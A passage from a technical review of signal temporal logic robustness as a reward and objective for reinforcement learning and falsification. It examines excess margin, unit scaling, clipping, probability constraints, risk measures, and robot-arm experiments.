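This did no harm on the benchmark, where the goal is to run as fast as possible. The extra speed also did not take more control effort. The policies trained with the five scores covered distances from 112 m to 542 m, and the two fastest had the lowest control costs.

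When Singh and Saha doubled the training time for SSS, the mean distance rose from 416 m to 464 m, but its standard deviation rose from 8 m to 206 m. They attribute this variation to the robot running so fast that its front leg sometimes hit its back leg. The margin in this test may have measured position instead of speed, but neither has an upper limit. A designer who needed only 0.1 m/s would have lost reliability and gained only speed they didn't need.

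Excess speed can also reduce a safety margin. On Ant and Humanoid, the SSS policies had slightly lower average robustness than the classical ones, which Singh and Saha attribute to faster movement. The difference was at most 0.02, and both SSS policies stayed safe in every test run.

In other tasks, gaining excess margin takes extra time. In the earlier example of a robot with 8 s left to reach the charger, the detour has higher robustness than the direct path, even though it takes 4 s longer and the formula does not require the extra clearance.

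Driving deeper into a goal region than necessary is often harmless. Stopping at the centre of the 0.2 m circle around the charger adds a few centimetres of travel and protects against position errors. But if the region were 100 m across, the same reward would lead the robot to drive 50 m past the edge.

If too much speed is undesirable, the designer can add an upper limit to the formula. Combining "speed at least 0.1 m/s" with "speed at most 1 m/s" gives two margins that add up to 0.9, and the smaller margin is largest at 0.55 m/s. The robot will then aim for the middle of the range, which the designer may not want either.

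### The scale problem in falsification

A falsification program tries inputs to a system and moves towards those with lower robustness, until the system violates its formula. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, describe what they call the scale problem, in which one quantity masks another because its numbers are larger. In their example, a car's speed must exceed 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The robustness is the lowest value over 30 s of

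max(4,000 − rpm, speed − 20).

To violate the formula, the search must make both terms negative at the same moment. The rpm term can be in the thousands and the speed term only in the tens, so their maximum mostly reflects the rpm. Measuring the engine's rotation in revolutions per hour would raise the threshold to 240,000 and make the masking worse. Zhang and colleagues add that sums and products have the same problem, and doubt that any fixed operator could easily avoid it.

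Their solution is to stop combining the two numbers. They treat the choice between the two conditions as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. On each attempt, the program picks one condition and tries to violate it. It favours the condition with the larger relative progress so far:

(highest robustness so far − latest robustness) / highest robustness so far.

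Changing units multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so this ratio stays the same. The program also occasionally tries the less promising condition. When "or" joins the conditions, the program measures the chosen one only when the other is already false.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with Breach, an established falsification program that used the same type of optimizer. They multiplied one signal in each formula by various powers of ten and made 30 attempts per version. The table shows how many attempts succeeded for a formula that requires a car's speed always to stay below 134 and its engine speed below 4,780 rpm.

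| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 |

An engineer might choose the factor of 10 to bring speed and rpm to a similar scale, but it made Breach much worse. Across the five speed limits tested this way, its average fell from 11.2 successes to 0.4. (The paper gives the starting value as 14.1, but that average includes three easier limits.)

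In this model the car can exceed the speed limit but not the rpm limit. After the rescaling, Breach kept trying to violate the rpm limit. The original units had helped because they kept the speed margin small enough to be the minimum. Equal scales therefore do not ensure that the minimum comes from the conjunct that can be violated.

The bandit method was less sensitive to units than Breach. On a fuel-control formula at its original scale, the bandit method averaged 16.4 successes and Breach averaged 14.4. When the signal was multiplied by 1,000, the bandit method averaged 15.0 and Breach 4.8. Some problems remained hard for the bandit method, and it handles only formulas that apply "always" to two conditions joined by "and" or "or".

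### Ranking candidates instead of comparing margins

*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) searches for inputs that satisfy a formula, which is closer to the purpose of a reward. Its main example compares three inputs to a car that has to reach third gear within 30 s while staying at or below 2,400 rpm and a speed of 60.

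| Input | Rpm margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Minimum | Rank score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full brake, no throttle | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| Moderate throttle, no brake | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| Another input | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

The minimum is highest for the car with its brake fully on, so this reward would give a learner a reason to stand still. Being two gears short counts as −2, while exceeding the engine limit by a trivial 9 rpm counts as −9.

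Sato and colleagues treat one conjunct as the objective and the others as constraints. They rank all the candidates by how badly they violate each constraint and by how many constraints they violate. Once at least one candidate meets every constraint, they also rank all the candidates by the objective. The score is the sum of these ranks, which have no units. They count a positive margin in a constraint as zero because they consider improvement beyond zero unnecessary.

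With the limit at 2,400 rpm, this ranking method succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts when rpm was the objective, but in only 6 when gear was. Breach succeeded in 7 with the same optimizer software. With the limit at 2,300 rpm, the method succeeded in 9 attempts with rpm as the objective and in none with gear, and Breach also succeeded in none. The choice of objective mattered less on a wind-turbine formula, where the method succeeded in 19 or 20 attempts and Breach in 16. The method removes the need to choose units, but the designer has to guess which conjunct will be hardest.

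Neither remedy gives ordinary reinforcement learning a fixed reward. The bandit method switches between conditions, and a rank depends on the other candidates in the batch. If a critic learned from ranks, the same run's value would fall as the rest of the batch improved. Ranking suits evolutionary methods better, because they only need to compare whole runs.

### Rescaling the margins in a reward

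Several simpler remedies keep a single numerical reward. The table shows what each does to a margin f, where R, c, s and w are positive.

| Remedy | Sign | Gradient at large margins | Meaning of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by a known range: f/R | Unchanged | Stays at 1/R | Share of the range |
| Clip from above: min(f, c) | Unchanged | Zero above c | True margin below c, "at least c" at the cap |
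| Squash: tanh(f/s) | Unchanged | Shrinks towards zero | A distorted margin, with large values almost equal |
| Adaptive normalization: f divided by a running scale | Unchanged | Varies during training | Size relative to the runs so far |
| Weight: wf | Unchanged | Stays at w | The margin in a different unit |

Dividing by the range removes the units but does not make the conjuncts equally demanding. In a room where distances go up to 10 m, the charger margin can never exceed 0.2/10 = 0.02, while the obstacle margin can reach 0.95. The charger then sets the minimum in every successful run that stays more than 0.7 m from the obstacle. Dividing each positive margin by its own maximum has the opposite effect. Margins of 0.3 for the obstacle and 0.05 for the charger become 0.03 and 0.25, so the obstacle sets the minimum and the robot gets a higher reward by moving further away from it.

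For a whole formula, the designer also has to choose the right range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example "speed always below 50, or rpm eventually above 2,700". If the speed never exceeds 5 and the rpm never exceeds 1,000, the robustness is 45, from the speed condition. This looks like a near violation compared with the maximum rpm margin of 2,100, but it is close to the maximum speed margin of 50. The paper recommends scaling by an "effective range" to avoid this mistake.

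### Clipping and squashing

Clipping robustness from above is the most direct way to stop rewarding excess margin. With a cap of 0.1 m, the direct path and the detour both score 0.1, and a small penalty per second is enough to make the robot take the direct path. Without that penalty, both paths earn the same reward.

A cap also reduces the harm from summing margins over time. With each margin capped at 0.1, the wide run past the obstacle totals 0.7 instead of 4.3, so it ranks below the narrow run, which still totals 1.0. A run that keeps every margin at or above the cap gets the highest possible total, so no violating run of the same length can match it. A satisfying run with smaller margins can still rank below a violating one. For example, a constant margin of 0.05 would total only 0.5, less than the wide run's 0.7.

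The robustness of a conjunction is the minimum over its conjuncts, so it cannot exceed the lowest cap. If the speed margin cannot exceed 0.1, the robot gets no extra reward for a distance margin above 0.1 m. The designer can avoid this by choosing a comfortable margin c for each conjunct and replacing its margin f with min(f/c, 1). With c set to 0.3 m for distance and 0.1 m/s for speed, the careful run scores 1 on both conjuncts. Expressing speed in millimetres per second changes both f and c from 0.1 to 100, so the score stays at 1. This method removes both the dependence on units and the reward for excess margin, but the designer must judge how much margin is enough.

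Clipping from below as well can remove the graded feedback that makes robustness useful. The table shows the reward for four runs with different closest distances to the charger.

| Limits on the margin | 3 m | 2 m | 0.25 m | 0.15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.8 | −1.8 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| ±1 | −1 | −1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| ±0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| ±0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

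Clipping robustness at ±0.01 gives every run more than 1 cm from the boundary one of two values, which effectively makes the reward a sparse yes-or-no signal again. Leaving the negative side unclipped avoids this.

The upper cap should not be too close to zero either. With a cap of zero, every satisfying run gets the same reward, even one that the slightest disturbance would make fail. A reasonable cap is at least as large as the disturbances the robot is likely to meet. With a known cap, the expected robustness can also be used to bound the satisfaction probability.

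Squashing the margin with tanh avoids a sharp corner but also flattens the reward for negative margins. With s = 0.5 m, moving from 3 m to 2 m from the charger raises the reward by only 0.0015, while moving from 1.2 m to 0.2 m raises it by 0.96. A learner that starts far away would gain almost no reward from its early progress. The designer can keep f for negative margins and use s·tanh(f/s) only for positive ones. The slope is 1 on both sides of zero, so the join is smooth.

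### Adaptive scales and weights

Li and colleagues suggest automatic or adaptive normalization as future work. One version would divide each margin by the largest size seen so far. This requires no prior knowledge of the ranges, but it changes the reward during training. If the largest margins so far are 0.5 m for distance and 0.2 m/s for speed, the careful run has scaled margins of 0.6 and 0.5 and a score of 0.5. If the robot later stands still for a whole run, the largest speed margin becomes 1 m/s and the careful run's score drops to 0.1. A critic would have to relearn that run's value, as it would if the designer changed the sharpness of a smooth minimum. Some programs also subtract a running average, which can change the sign. Estimating the scales from a batch of trial runs and then fixing them avoids both problems.

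Under a minimum, increasing a conjunct's weight can make it less important. Weighting the speed margin by 1,000 is the same as measuring speed in millimetres per second instead of metres per second. Speed then matters more when both conjuncts fail but less when both hold, because its larger positive margin no longer sets the minimum. To give a conjunct priority in both cases, the designer has to multiply its negative margins by a weight w > 1 and divide its positive margins by w.

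With w = 10 on distance, the distance margin becomes 0.03 in the careful run and −3 in the reckless run, and it is the minimum in both. The sign is still correct, but the slope changes by a factor of 100 at the boundary. In an averaged score, a weight is, as usual, a share of the total, and a heavily weighted conjunct can make up for larger failures in other conjuncts.

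## Expected robustness and the probability of satisfaction

Wheels slip and sensors are noisy, so a policy's trajectory, and therefore its robustness, varies from run to run. A designer can maximize either the expected robustness, which is the average over many runs, or the probability that a run satisfies the specification.

These aims can favour different policies. Suppose a cautious policy always scores 0.1, while a bold one scores 1 with probability 0.8 and −0.5 otherwise. The bold policy has a higher expected robustness, 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, but it fails one time in five. A learner that receives robustness as its terminal reward will choose the bold policy. Soundness ensures that no violating run outscores a satisfying one, but high scores in some runs can still offset failures in others.

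Maximizing the satisfaction probability has the opposite weakness, because it ignores margins. A policy that always clears the obstacle by 1 mm scores the same as one that always clears it by a metre.

### What a cap guarantees

If robustness can never exceed some positive number M, its mean sets a lower limit on the satisfaction probability p. Satisfying runs score at most M and violating runs at most 0, so the mean is at most pM. Therefore

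p ≥ expected robustness / M.

For the bold policy, M = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.7 on the probability of satisfaction, close to the true value of 0.8. For the cautious policy, the same M gives a bound of only 0.1, although the policy always succeeds. If the reward is capped at 0.1, the cautious policy's mean equals the cap, which proves that it always succeeds, and the bold policy's mean drops to 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.02. With any cap below 0.25, the cautious policy has the higher mean, so the learner selects it.

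A low cap on robustness can favour the policy that fails more often, because large failures count in full. Suppose one policy misses by 1 cm in half of its runs, and another misses by 2 m in 1% of its runs. If the cap is 1 cm and every successful run reaches it, their means are 0 and about −1 cm, so maximising the mean selects the policy that fails half the time. Clipping at −1 cm as well reverses the order. With very tight limits of ±c, the mean approaches c(2p − 1), where p is the probability of satisfaction. This ranks policies by p alone, but the reward gives almost no graded feedback.

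### An argument that the two aims agree

Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, argue that for some systems a policy that maximizes expected robustness also maximizes the satisfaction probability. They divide the robot's surroundings into cells, use the recent sequence of cells as the state, and consider formulas of the form "eventually ψ". Their proof makes three assumptions:

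- Each state settles whether ψ holds: either every trajectory through that sequence of cells satisfies ψ, or none does.
- Robustness has a lower and an upper limit.
- States nearer to the satisfying set, or deeper inside it, tend to have higher robustness. More exactly, for any threshold, they are at least as likely to exceed it.

The proof writes expected robustness as

pG − (1 − p)L,

where G is the average robustness of satisfying runs and L is the average shortfall of violating ones. The derivative with respect to p is G + L, which is positive, so Jones and colleagues conclude that whatever raises expected robustness also raises p.

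This derivative treats G and L as constants, but changing the policy usually changes them too. Suppose the cautious policy from earlier takes a safe road and reaches the edge of the target region just before the deadline, which gives a robustness of 0.1. The bold policy takes a short cut and arrives early enough to drive on to the centre, which gives a robustness of 1, but one time in five the robot slides into a ditch outside the region and stays there, which gives −0.5. All three assumptions can hold here, yet the short cut has a higher mean robustness and a lower probability of satisfaction.

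The conclusion is correct if all successes have the same robustness and all failures have the same robustness, since G and L are then constant. Jones and colleagues also give a reason, independent of the proof, to prefer robustness. If no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero, so maximizing that probability does not favor any policy. Maximizing expected robustness still brings the robot as close to success, on average, as it can get.

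### Training for each aim

Jones and colleagues trained a simulated robot for each aim on two tasks. In one, it had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a short time. In the other, it had to visit a blue and a green region at least once each in every window of 4 time units. Aksaray and colleagues ran a similar comparison the following year on the two grid tasks described earlier, which were to reach a corner region and to visit two cells repeatedly.

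| Task | Trained for | Satisfaction probability | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and leave (Jones and colleagues) | Probability | 1 | 0.229 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.262 |
| Repeated visits (Jones and colleagues) | Probability | 0 | −0.643 |
| | Robustness | 1 | 0.105 |
| Reach a corner (Aksaray and colleagues) | Probability | 0.999 | 0.523 |
| | Robustness | 1.000 | 1.497 |
| Repeated visits (Aksaray and colleagues) | Probability | 0.732 | 0.084 |
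| | Robustness | 0.936 | 0.422 |

On the corner task, the policy trained for robustness usually drove to the deepest cell, where robustness is 1.5. Its mean robustness of 1.497 proves a satisfaction probability of at least 0.998. The policy trained for probability mostly stayed in the region's outer cells, where robustness is only 0.5 but the formula is still satisfied.

The results for repeated visits are more surprising, because training for robustness produced a higher satisfaction probability than training for probability itself. Both papers attribute this to the "partial credit" that robustness gives a robot that almost alternates between the regions. With a true-or-false reward, the learner has to search more or less at random until it finds a run that satisfies the formula.

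This explanation fits the experiment by Jones and colleagues well. Their probability reward depends on whether every window satisfies the requirement, so a run with one bad window gets as little reward as a run with no good windows. Aksaray and colleagues' probability reward is less sparse because it scores each window separately, so a robot that satisfies the requirement in more windows gets more reward, even if the whole run fails. This may be why their probability-trained policy reached 0.732 instead of 0.

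In Aksaray and colleagues' setup, the robot's position is always the centre of a cell, so every run that satisfies the repeated-visit formula has a robustness of exactly 0.5. The two policies can therefore differ only in how often and how badly they fail. Calculated from the reported means, the average robustness was about −1.05 over the probability-trained policy's 134 failures and about −0.72 over the other policy's 32.

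The length of training probably mattered too. Aksaray and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 0.95 after every episode, so it fell below 0.0001 within the first 200 of 2,000 episodes. The convergence theorem they cite requires the learning rates to add up to infinity, but theirs add up to 19. The probability-trained learner therefore had little chance to correct its early estimates. The robustness reward could still change the estimates later in training, because a single window with robustness −1.5 gives a penalty of about 4 × 10³². The experiment mainly shows which reward produces more learning in a short time.

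Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, trained for longer and found almost no difference between a true-or-false reward and a graded one. On a similar task with repeated visits, the satisfaction probability was 0.648 with the true-or-false reward and 0.657 with the graded reward after 10,000 episodes, with the learning rate kept at or above 0.0001. Both rewards also accounted for possible delays, so this is not a direct replication, but the result is consistent with a graded reward speeding up learning more than it changes the final policy.

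### A logarithm inside an average

Aksaray and colleagues state a theorem that the policy maximizing the expected sum of their exponential step rewards comes within log(n)/β of the best possible expected robustness, where β is the sharpness and n is the number of scored windows. They give the same bound for the satisfaction probability. For the corner task, with β = 50 and n = 8, the loss would be at most 0.042.

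The proof assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum S also has the highest expected log S, because the logarithm is an increasing function. This may not hold when outcomes are random. For example, an even chance of 1 or 100 has a higher average than a guaranteed 20, but a lower average logarithm.

The error can be large. Take an "eventually" formula and suppose that one window determines the score of each run. One policy achieves a robustness of 0.9 every time, while the other has an even chance of 1 or 0. At β = 50, the expected rewards are

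- certain 0.9: e^45 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹
- even chance of 1 or 0: (e^50 + 1)/2 ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹.

The learner prefers the gamble by a factor of 74, although the gamble's expected robustness is only 0.5. The loss is 0.4, about ten times the theorem's bound. "Always" formulas have the opposite bias, because the reward is then −e^(−βρ), which penalizes low scores very heavily. The table shows the guaranteed robustness that the learner would value the same as an even chance of 1 or 0.

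| Objective at β = 50 | Equivalent certain robustness |
|---|---|
| Expected robustness | 0.5 |
| Exponential reward for "eventually" | 0.986 |
| Exponential reward for "always" | 0.014 |

The exponential reward therefore makes the learner seek risk for "eventually" and avoid it for "always". Raising β strengthens both biases. It improves the approximation of the maximum within each run, but it moves the ranking of policies with random outcomes further from their ranking by expected robustness.

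The version for probability scores each window 1 or 0 instead, so at β = 50 the rewards are

| Formula | Window satisfies | Window violates |
|---|---|---|
| "Eventually" | about 5 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| "Always" | about −2 × 10⁻²² | −1 |

The sum is almost exactly proportional to the number of satisfying windows for "eventually", and almost exactly minus the number of violating windows for "always". Neither is the probability of satisfaction. Suppose one route always takes the robot through its target region for one step, while another gets it there half the time but lets it stay for four steps. The learner prefers the second route because its expected count is 2 instead of 1, even though it fails in half the runs. For "always", the learner prefers a policy that violates one window in every run to one that violates ten windows in 20% of runs and none in the rest, even though the first never satisfies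 the formula and the second satisfies it in 80% of runs.

The count of failing windows is still useful for "always". The probability that at least one window fails is at most the expected count, so a policy that averages 0.05 failing windows per run satisfies the formula at least 95% of the time. If some policy can satisfy the formula every time, the policy with the lowest expected count will too. Otherwise, the lowest-count policy's failure probability can be up to n times the lowest possible, where n is the number of windows. This guarantee is weak in the repeated-visit task, where n is 13.

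Later work repeats this argument. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (Ikemoto and Ushio, 2022) includes the same step with the logarithm. Wang and colleagues state that their policy approaches the best one as β goes to infinity, but increasing β only makes the true-or-false reward more exactly proportional to the number of satisfying steps. In one of their tests, the robot had to reach a storage area and stay there for 2 steps, but it stayed until the end of the run, as one would expect with such a reward.

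The convergence proof by Jones and colleagues has a related problem. It supports their method for maximizing the probability of satisfaction but not for maximizing expected robustness. For "eventually", the update rule takes the larger of the current window's robustness and the expected value of what follows. Suppose the current window has robustness 0.5, the next has 0, and the last has 1 or 0 with equal probability. The highest robustness in the run is then 1 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.75, but the update rule gives max(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. The rule is exact for true-or-false scores, because one satisfying window is enough to satisfy the formula.

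The terminal reward and the difference reward of Nägele and colleagues both avoid these errors.

### Probability as a constraint

Often the designer wants to combine aims. For example, a delivery robot might need to complete its task in 90% of runs and otherwise use as little fuel as possible. The outer flag of Kalagarla and colleagues makes this possible because, if the reward is the flag's final value, the mean reward equals the probability of satisfaction.

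They enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ on falling short of the required probability. The learner minimizes

expected cost + λ × (required probability − satisfaction probability).

The method alternates between two steps. Q-learning first finds a good policy for the current weight on satisfying the specification. The weight then rises if that policy fails too often and falls if it succeeds more often than required. The final policy reproduces the average behaviour of all the policies found, so it may choose its actions partly at random.

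They tested this on two grids, with a cost of 1 for each straight move, 2 for each diagonal move and nothing for staying put. In the reach task, the robot had to get to a corner region within 7 steps and stay there for one more. In the patrol task, it had to keep visiting two cells.

| Task | Required probability | Measured probability | Mean cost | Reported optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
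| Reach | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
| Patrol | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

Each measured probability comes from 10,000 runs, so the shortfall of 0.003 in the second row is within sampling error. The optimal cost in the first row seems too high, because a robot could follow the best policy for a probability of 0.9 in five out of nine runs and stay put in the rest. It would then succeed in half of all runs at an average cost of about 4.2. The lowest-cost way to meet a probability constraint may therefore be to make no attempt in some runs. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to require a higher probability or add a cost for not trying.

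Kalagarla and colleagues use flags and a Q-table, which require a finite set of positions. Ikemoto and Ushio handle continuous positions and actions by combining a Lagrange multiplier with neural networks. One critic predicts the ordinary reward, which penalizes fuel use and leaving the working area. Another predicts the sum of the true-or-false exponential rewards. The multiplier rises when the second prediction is below a chosen threshold and falls when it is above.

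This threshold does not set a satisfaction probability. In the patrol task, a two-wheeled robot has to visit each of two regions at least once in every window of 100 samples for about 1,000 steps. With β = 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, each violating window subtracts 1 from the total reward, multiplied by 0.99 for every step that has passed. The constraint requires the expected total to be at least −40. A robot that first reaches both regions at step 40 loses about 33, even though the formula doesn't count those early windows. If it then patrols perfectly until step 500 and stops, it loses less than 1 more, because the discount makes later penalties very small. Its total of about −34 meets the constraint, but the run violates the formula.

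In their other task, the constraint is much stricter than the formula. The formula requires the robot to stay in one of the regions for 50 consecutive samples at some point. To reach the constraint's threshold of 35, the robot has to enter a region by about step 53 and stay there until the end of the 500-step run. A robot that arrives at step 300 and stays for exactly 50 samples satisfies the formula but collects only about 0.03.

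Training on both objectives from the start often failed. On the patrol task the learner took a long time to approach the threshold, and on the staying task it remained well below it. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore trained for the formula alone during the first 300,000 of 600,000 steps, so that the learner would have enough successful experience before it had to save fuel. The learner then came close to the threshold on both tasks. Soft actor-critic and TD3 met the threshold on the patrol task, but DDPG, an older algorithm that tends to overestimate future rewards, did not. Removing the correction for overestimation from soft actor-critic also made it worse at satisfying the formula once fuel use counted. Overestimation is a particular problem here because the multiplier depends on the critic's prediction. If the critic wrongly predicts that the policy meets the constraint, the penalty for violating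 it falls.

### Judging a policy by its worst runs

A probability constraint treats all failures alike, which can be inappropriate when some are much more serious than others. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead measure how low robustness falls in the worst runs. They build on *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021), which introduced the idea, and use two measures from finance. Both treat negative robustness as a cost, but they are easier to read with the sign reversed. At a level of 90%,

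- value-at-risk gives the robustness that at least 90% of runs reach
- conditional value-at-risk gives the average robustness of the worst 10% of runs.

The table compares these measures for four policies.

| Robustness of the policy's runs | Mean | Satisfaction probability | Reached by at least 90% | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 80%, −0.5 in 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
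| 0.5 in 95%, −4 in 5% | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| 0.5 in 85%, −0.05 in 15% | 0.42 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The third policy looks excellent by value-at-risk because its serious failures are all in the worst 10% of runs, which that measure ignores. The average of the worst 10% includes them. If either measure is positive, at least 90% of runs satisfy the formula.

Lindemann and colleagues illustrate value-at-risk with an electrical circuit whose resistance is uncertain. A capacitor starts at 5 V, and its voltage must be at most 1 V from 2 s onwards. At least 90% of 100,000 simulated runs had a robustness of about 0.38 or more. In 90% of cases, the voltage could therefore be up to about 0.38 V higher than expected without breaking the requirement. This tolerance cannot be worked out from the probability of satisfaction alone.

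They estimate both measures from recorded runs, without knowing the distribution of outcomes, and give bounds that hold with a chosen confidence. For value-at-risk at the 90% level with 95% confidence, their formula gives no finite upper bound with fewer than 185 runs. At the 99% level, it needs more than 18,000. The bounds for conditional value-at-risk require robustness to lie within a known range. If that range is 1 m wide, 1,000 runs at the 90% level give an error margin of 0.45 m.

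Lindemann and colleagues suggest clipping robustness to obtain such a range, since a run below the lower limit has already violated the formula. But clipping hides how severe the worst failures are. With a lower limit of −0.5, the third policy's average over its worst 10% of runs rises from −1.75 to 0. A designer who chooses this measure because severity matters should set the lower limit below the robustness of the worst plausible failure.

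These measures evaluate a finished controller, but conditional value-at-risk also has a simple connection to training. The average of the worst 10% equals the highest value, over all choices of c, of

c − (c − expected value of min(ρ, c)) / 0.1.

For a fixed c, the only part that depends on the policy is the expected value of min(ρ, c), the robustness capped at c. Training with this capped terminal reward therefore improves a lower bound on the average robustness of the policy's worst runs. The bound is exact when c is the robustness that 90% of runs reach. The cap from the previous section can therefore also be used to focus training on bad runs. The designer can estimate c from trial runs.

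### Tolerating delays

A policy can have a high satisfaction probability and wide spatial margins but still fail if everything happens slightly late. Wang and colleagues use Donzé and Maler's time robustness to define two aims for reinforcement learning:

- maximize the probability that a run satisfies the formula under every delay of up to δ steps
- maximize the expected value of the lowest spatial robustness over those delays.

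To check the delayed versions, the learner needs δ more samples of history than usual. At each step, the program evaluates the inner formula for every delay from 0 to δ and uses the worst result in an exponential reward. This reward has the logarithm problem described above. For the second aim, the proof also shows only that the new objective is a lower bound on the original one, up to a known error. Maximizing a lower bound may not maximize the original objective.

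A simulated warehouse robot was trained on two tasks: reaching a storage area and staying there for 2 steps (δ = 2), and repeatedly visiting two loading stations (δ = 1). The table shows the results of 1,000 test runs per policy.

| Task | Aim | Satisfies the formula | Also tolerates delays up to δ | Mean spatial robustness | Mean time robustness, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Probability | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.994 | 8.782 |
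| Reach | Worst-case robustness | 0.957 | 0.950 | 1.274 | 8.154 |
| Patrol | Probability | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.043 | −3.760 |
| Patrol | Worst-case robustness | 0.657 | 0.568 | 0.079 | −3.626 |

On the reach task, nearly every successful run could also tolerate the delays, which is unsurprising for a robot that takes the shortest path and then stays at its destination. On the patrol task, about one successful run in seven could not tolerate a delay of even one step. Wang and colleagues did not train a comparison policy that ignored delays, so the results do not show how much their training objectives improved tolerance. They also calculated tolerance from recorded trajectories instead of adding delays to the simulation.

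In the patrol results, mean time robustness diverges from the probability of satisfaction, as mean spatial robustness does. Both policies satisfied the formula in about 65% of runs, yet their mean time robustness was negative. A violating run has negative time robustness, with a magnitude equal to the time shift over which the violation persists. The failed patrols had large enough negative values to outweigh the successful majority.

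## Evidence from robot arms and legged robots

Most of the experiments described so far compare one logic-based score with another. Engineers also need to know whether training with such a score produces a better robot than training with a hand-written reward, and the answer depends partly on who chooses the performance measure.

### A simulated arm

Li and colleagues, who introduced TLTL, believed they were the first to use a temporal logic reward with continuous states and actions. They simulated an arm with three joints that moves in a plane. In the simpler task, the gripper had to come within 0.2 of a goal and stay there while avoiding two round obstacles. The learner received robustness as a terminal reward.

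They compared this with two hand-designed rewards. The discrete one paid 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The continuous one was

r = −c₁ × (distance to the goal) + c₂ × (sum of the distances to the obstacles).

In the harder task, the gripper had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, and avoid three obstacles.

Every learner used relative entropy policy search, with four random seeds per combination. Li and colleagues chose the weights of the continuous reward by grid search and reported the best outcome. They also tried the hand-designed rewards with a version of the algorithm that uses step-by-step feedback, but this helped only slightly. The tuned continuous reward did about as well as robustness on the simpler task but much worse on the harder one, where the discrete reward produced no useful policy.

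Li and colleagues compared all the learners by their average TLTL robustness across runs. Only one had trained on that quantity, which also increases with clearance beyond what the task requires. The share of runs that satisfied the formula would have been a more neutral measure.

The continuous reward also omitted the radii of the goal and the obstacles, which the formula includes. Tuning the weights cannot make up for this. Each centimetre the gripper moves straight towards the goal reduces its distance to each obstacle's centre by at most 1 cm. With two obstacles and c₁ greater than 2c₂, the reward therefore rises all the way along a straight line to the goal, even if the line passes through an obstacle. With c₁ less than 2c₂, the gripper may get more reward by retreating from both obstacles than by reaching the goal. A penalty that applied only inside the obstacles would have been a stronger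 baseline.

The printed formula for the harder task also rules out return visits too strictly: once the gripper is in a goal region, it must be outside that region from the next sample onwards. A gripper that spends two successive samples in a region violates the formula, even if it visits all three goals in the right order. To satisfy the formula with robustness ρ, the gripper must move from a depth of ρ inside the region to a distance of ρ outside it in one step, which limits robustness to half the distance it moves in that step. The continuous reward did not include this requirement, so its low robustness on the harder task may partly reflect ordinary visits that lasted more than one sample.

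### Toast on a real robot

Li and colleagues then trained a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, to put a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the gripper never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot, to stay closed until it got there and to stay open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of 10 attempts each, and they removed the toaster during training so that the arm could safely pass through the toaster's position.

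The hand-designed reward had three terms with manually tuned weights. It penalized distance from the slot, rewarded distance from the toaster, and penalized the gripper for being open before it came within 3 cm of the slot and for being closed afterwards. The policy trained with robustness succeeded in 10 of 10 trials, while the policy trained with the hand-designed reward failed to learn when to open the gripper.

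This result is better evidence than the learning curves because it concerns the physical task. But ten successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%, and they cover only one task. The hand-designed baseline reward was also weak. Its first two terms pulled in nearly opposite directions because the slot is in the toaster. It rewarded opening the gripper only after the arm had come within 3 cm of the slot, so a learner that rarely got that close had little chance to learn the timing. The formula also specified the gripper's orientation, which the baseline left out.

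Someone also had to rescale the gripper's margins by hand for the robustness reward, as mentioned earlier, so both rewards depended on manually chosen relative scales. The formula did not limit joint effort, and Li and colleagues report in the conference version that the trained arm quivered slightly.

The longer version has an error in its expression for the robustness of the toast formula. "Hit neither the table nor the toaster" is the negation of an "or", so its robustness should be the minimum of the two clearances, but the printed expression takes their maximum. If the gripper is 2 cm inside the toaster and 30 cm above the table, the correct value is −0.02 m, but the printed expression gives 0.3 m. The robot could then hit either object without penalty as long as it stayed clear of the other.

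The maximum is probably a misprint for the minimum. Li and colleagues write that the learner's penalty grew as the gripper went deeper into the toaster region, which is consistent with a minimum. The conference version omits the expression.

### Cart-pole and quadrotor baselines

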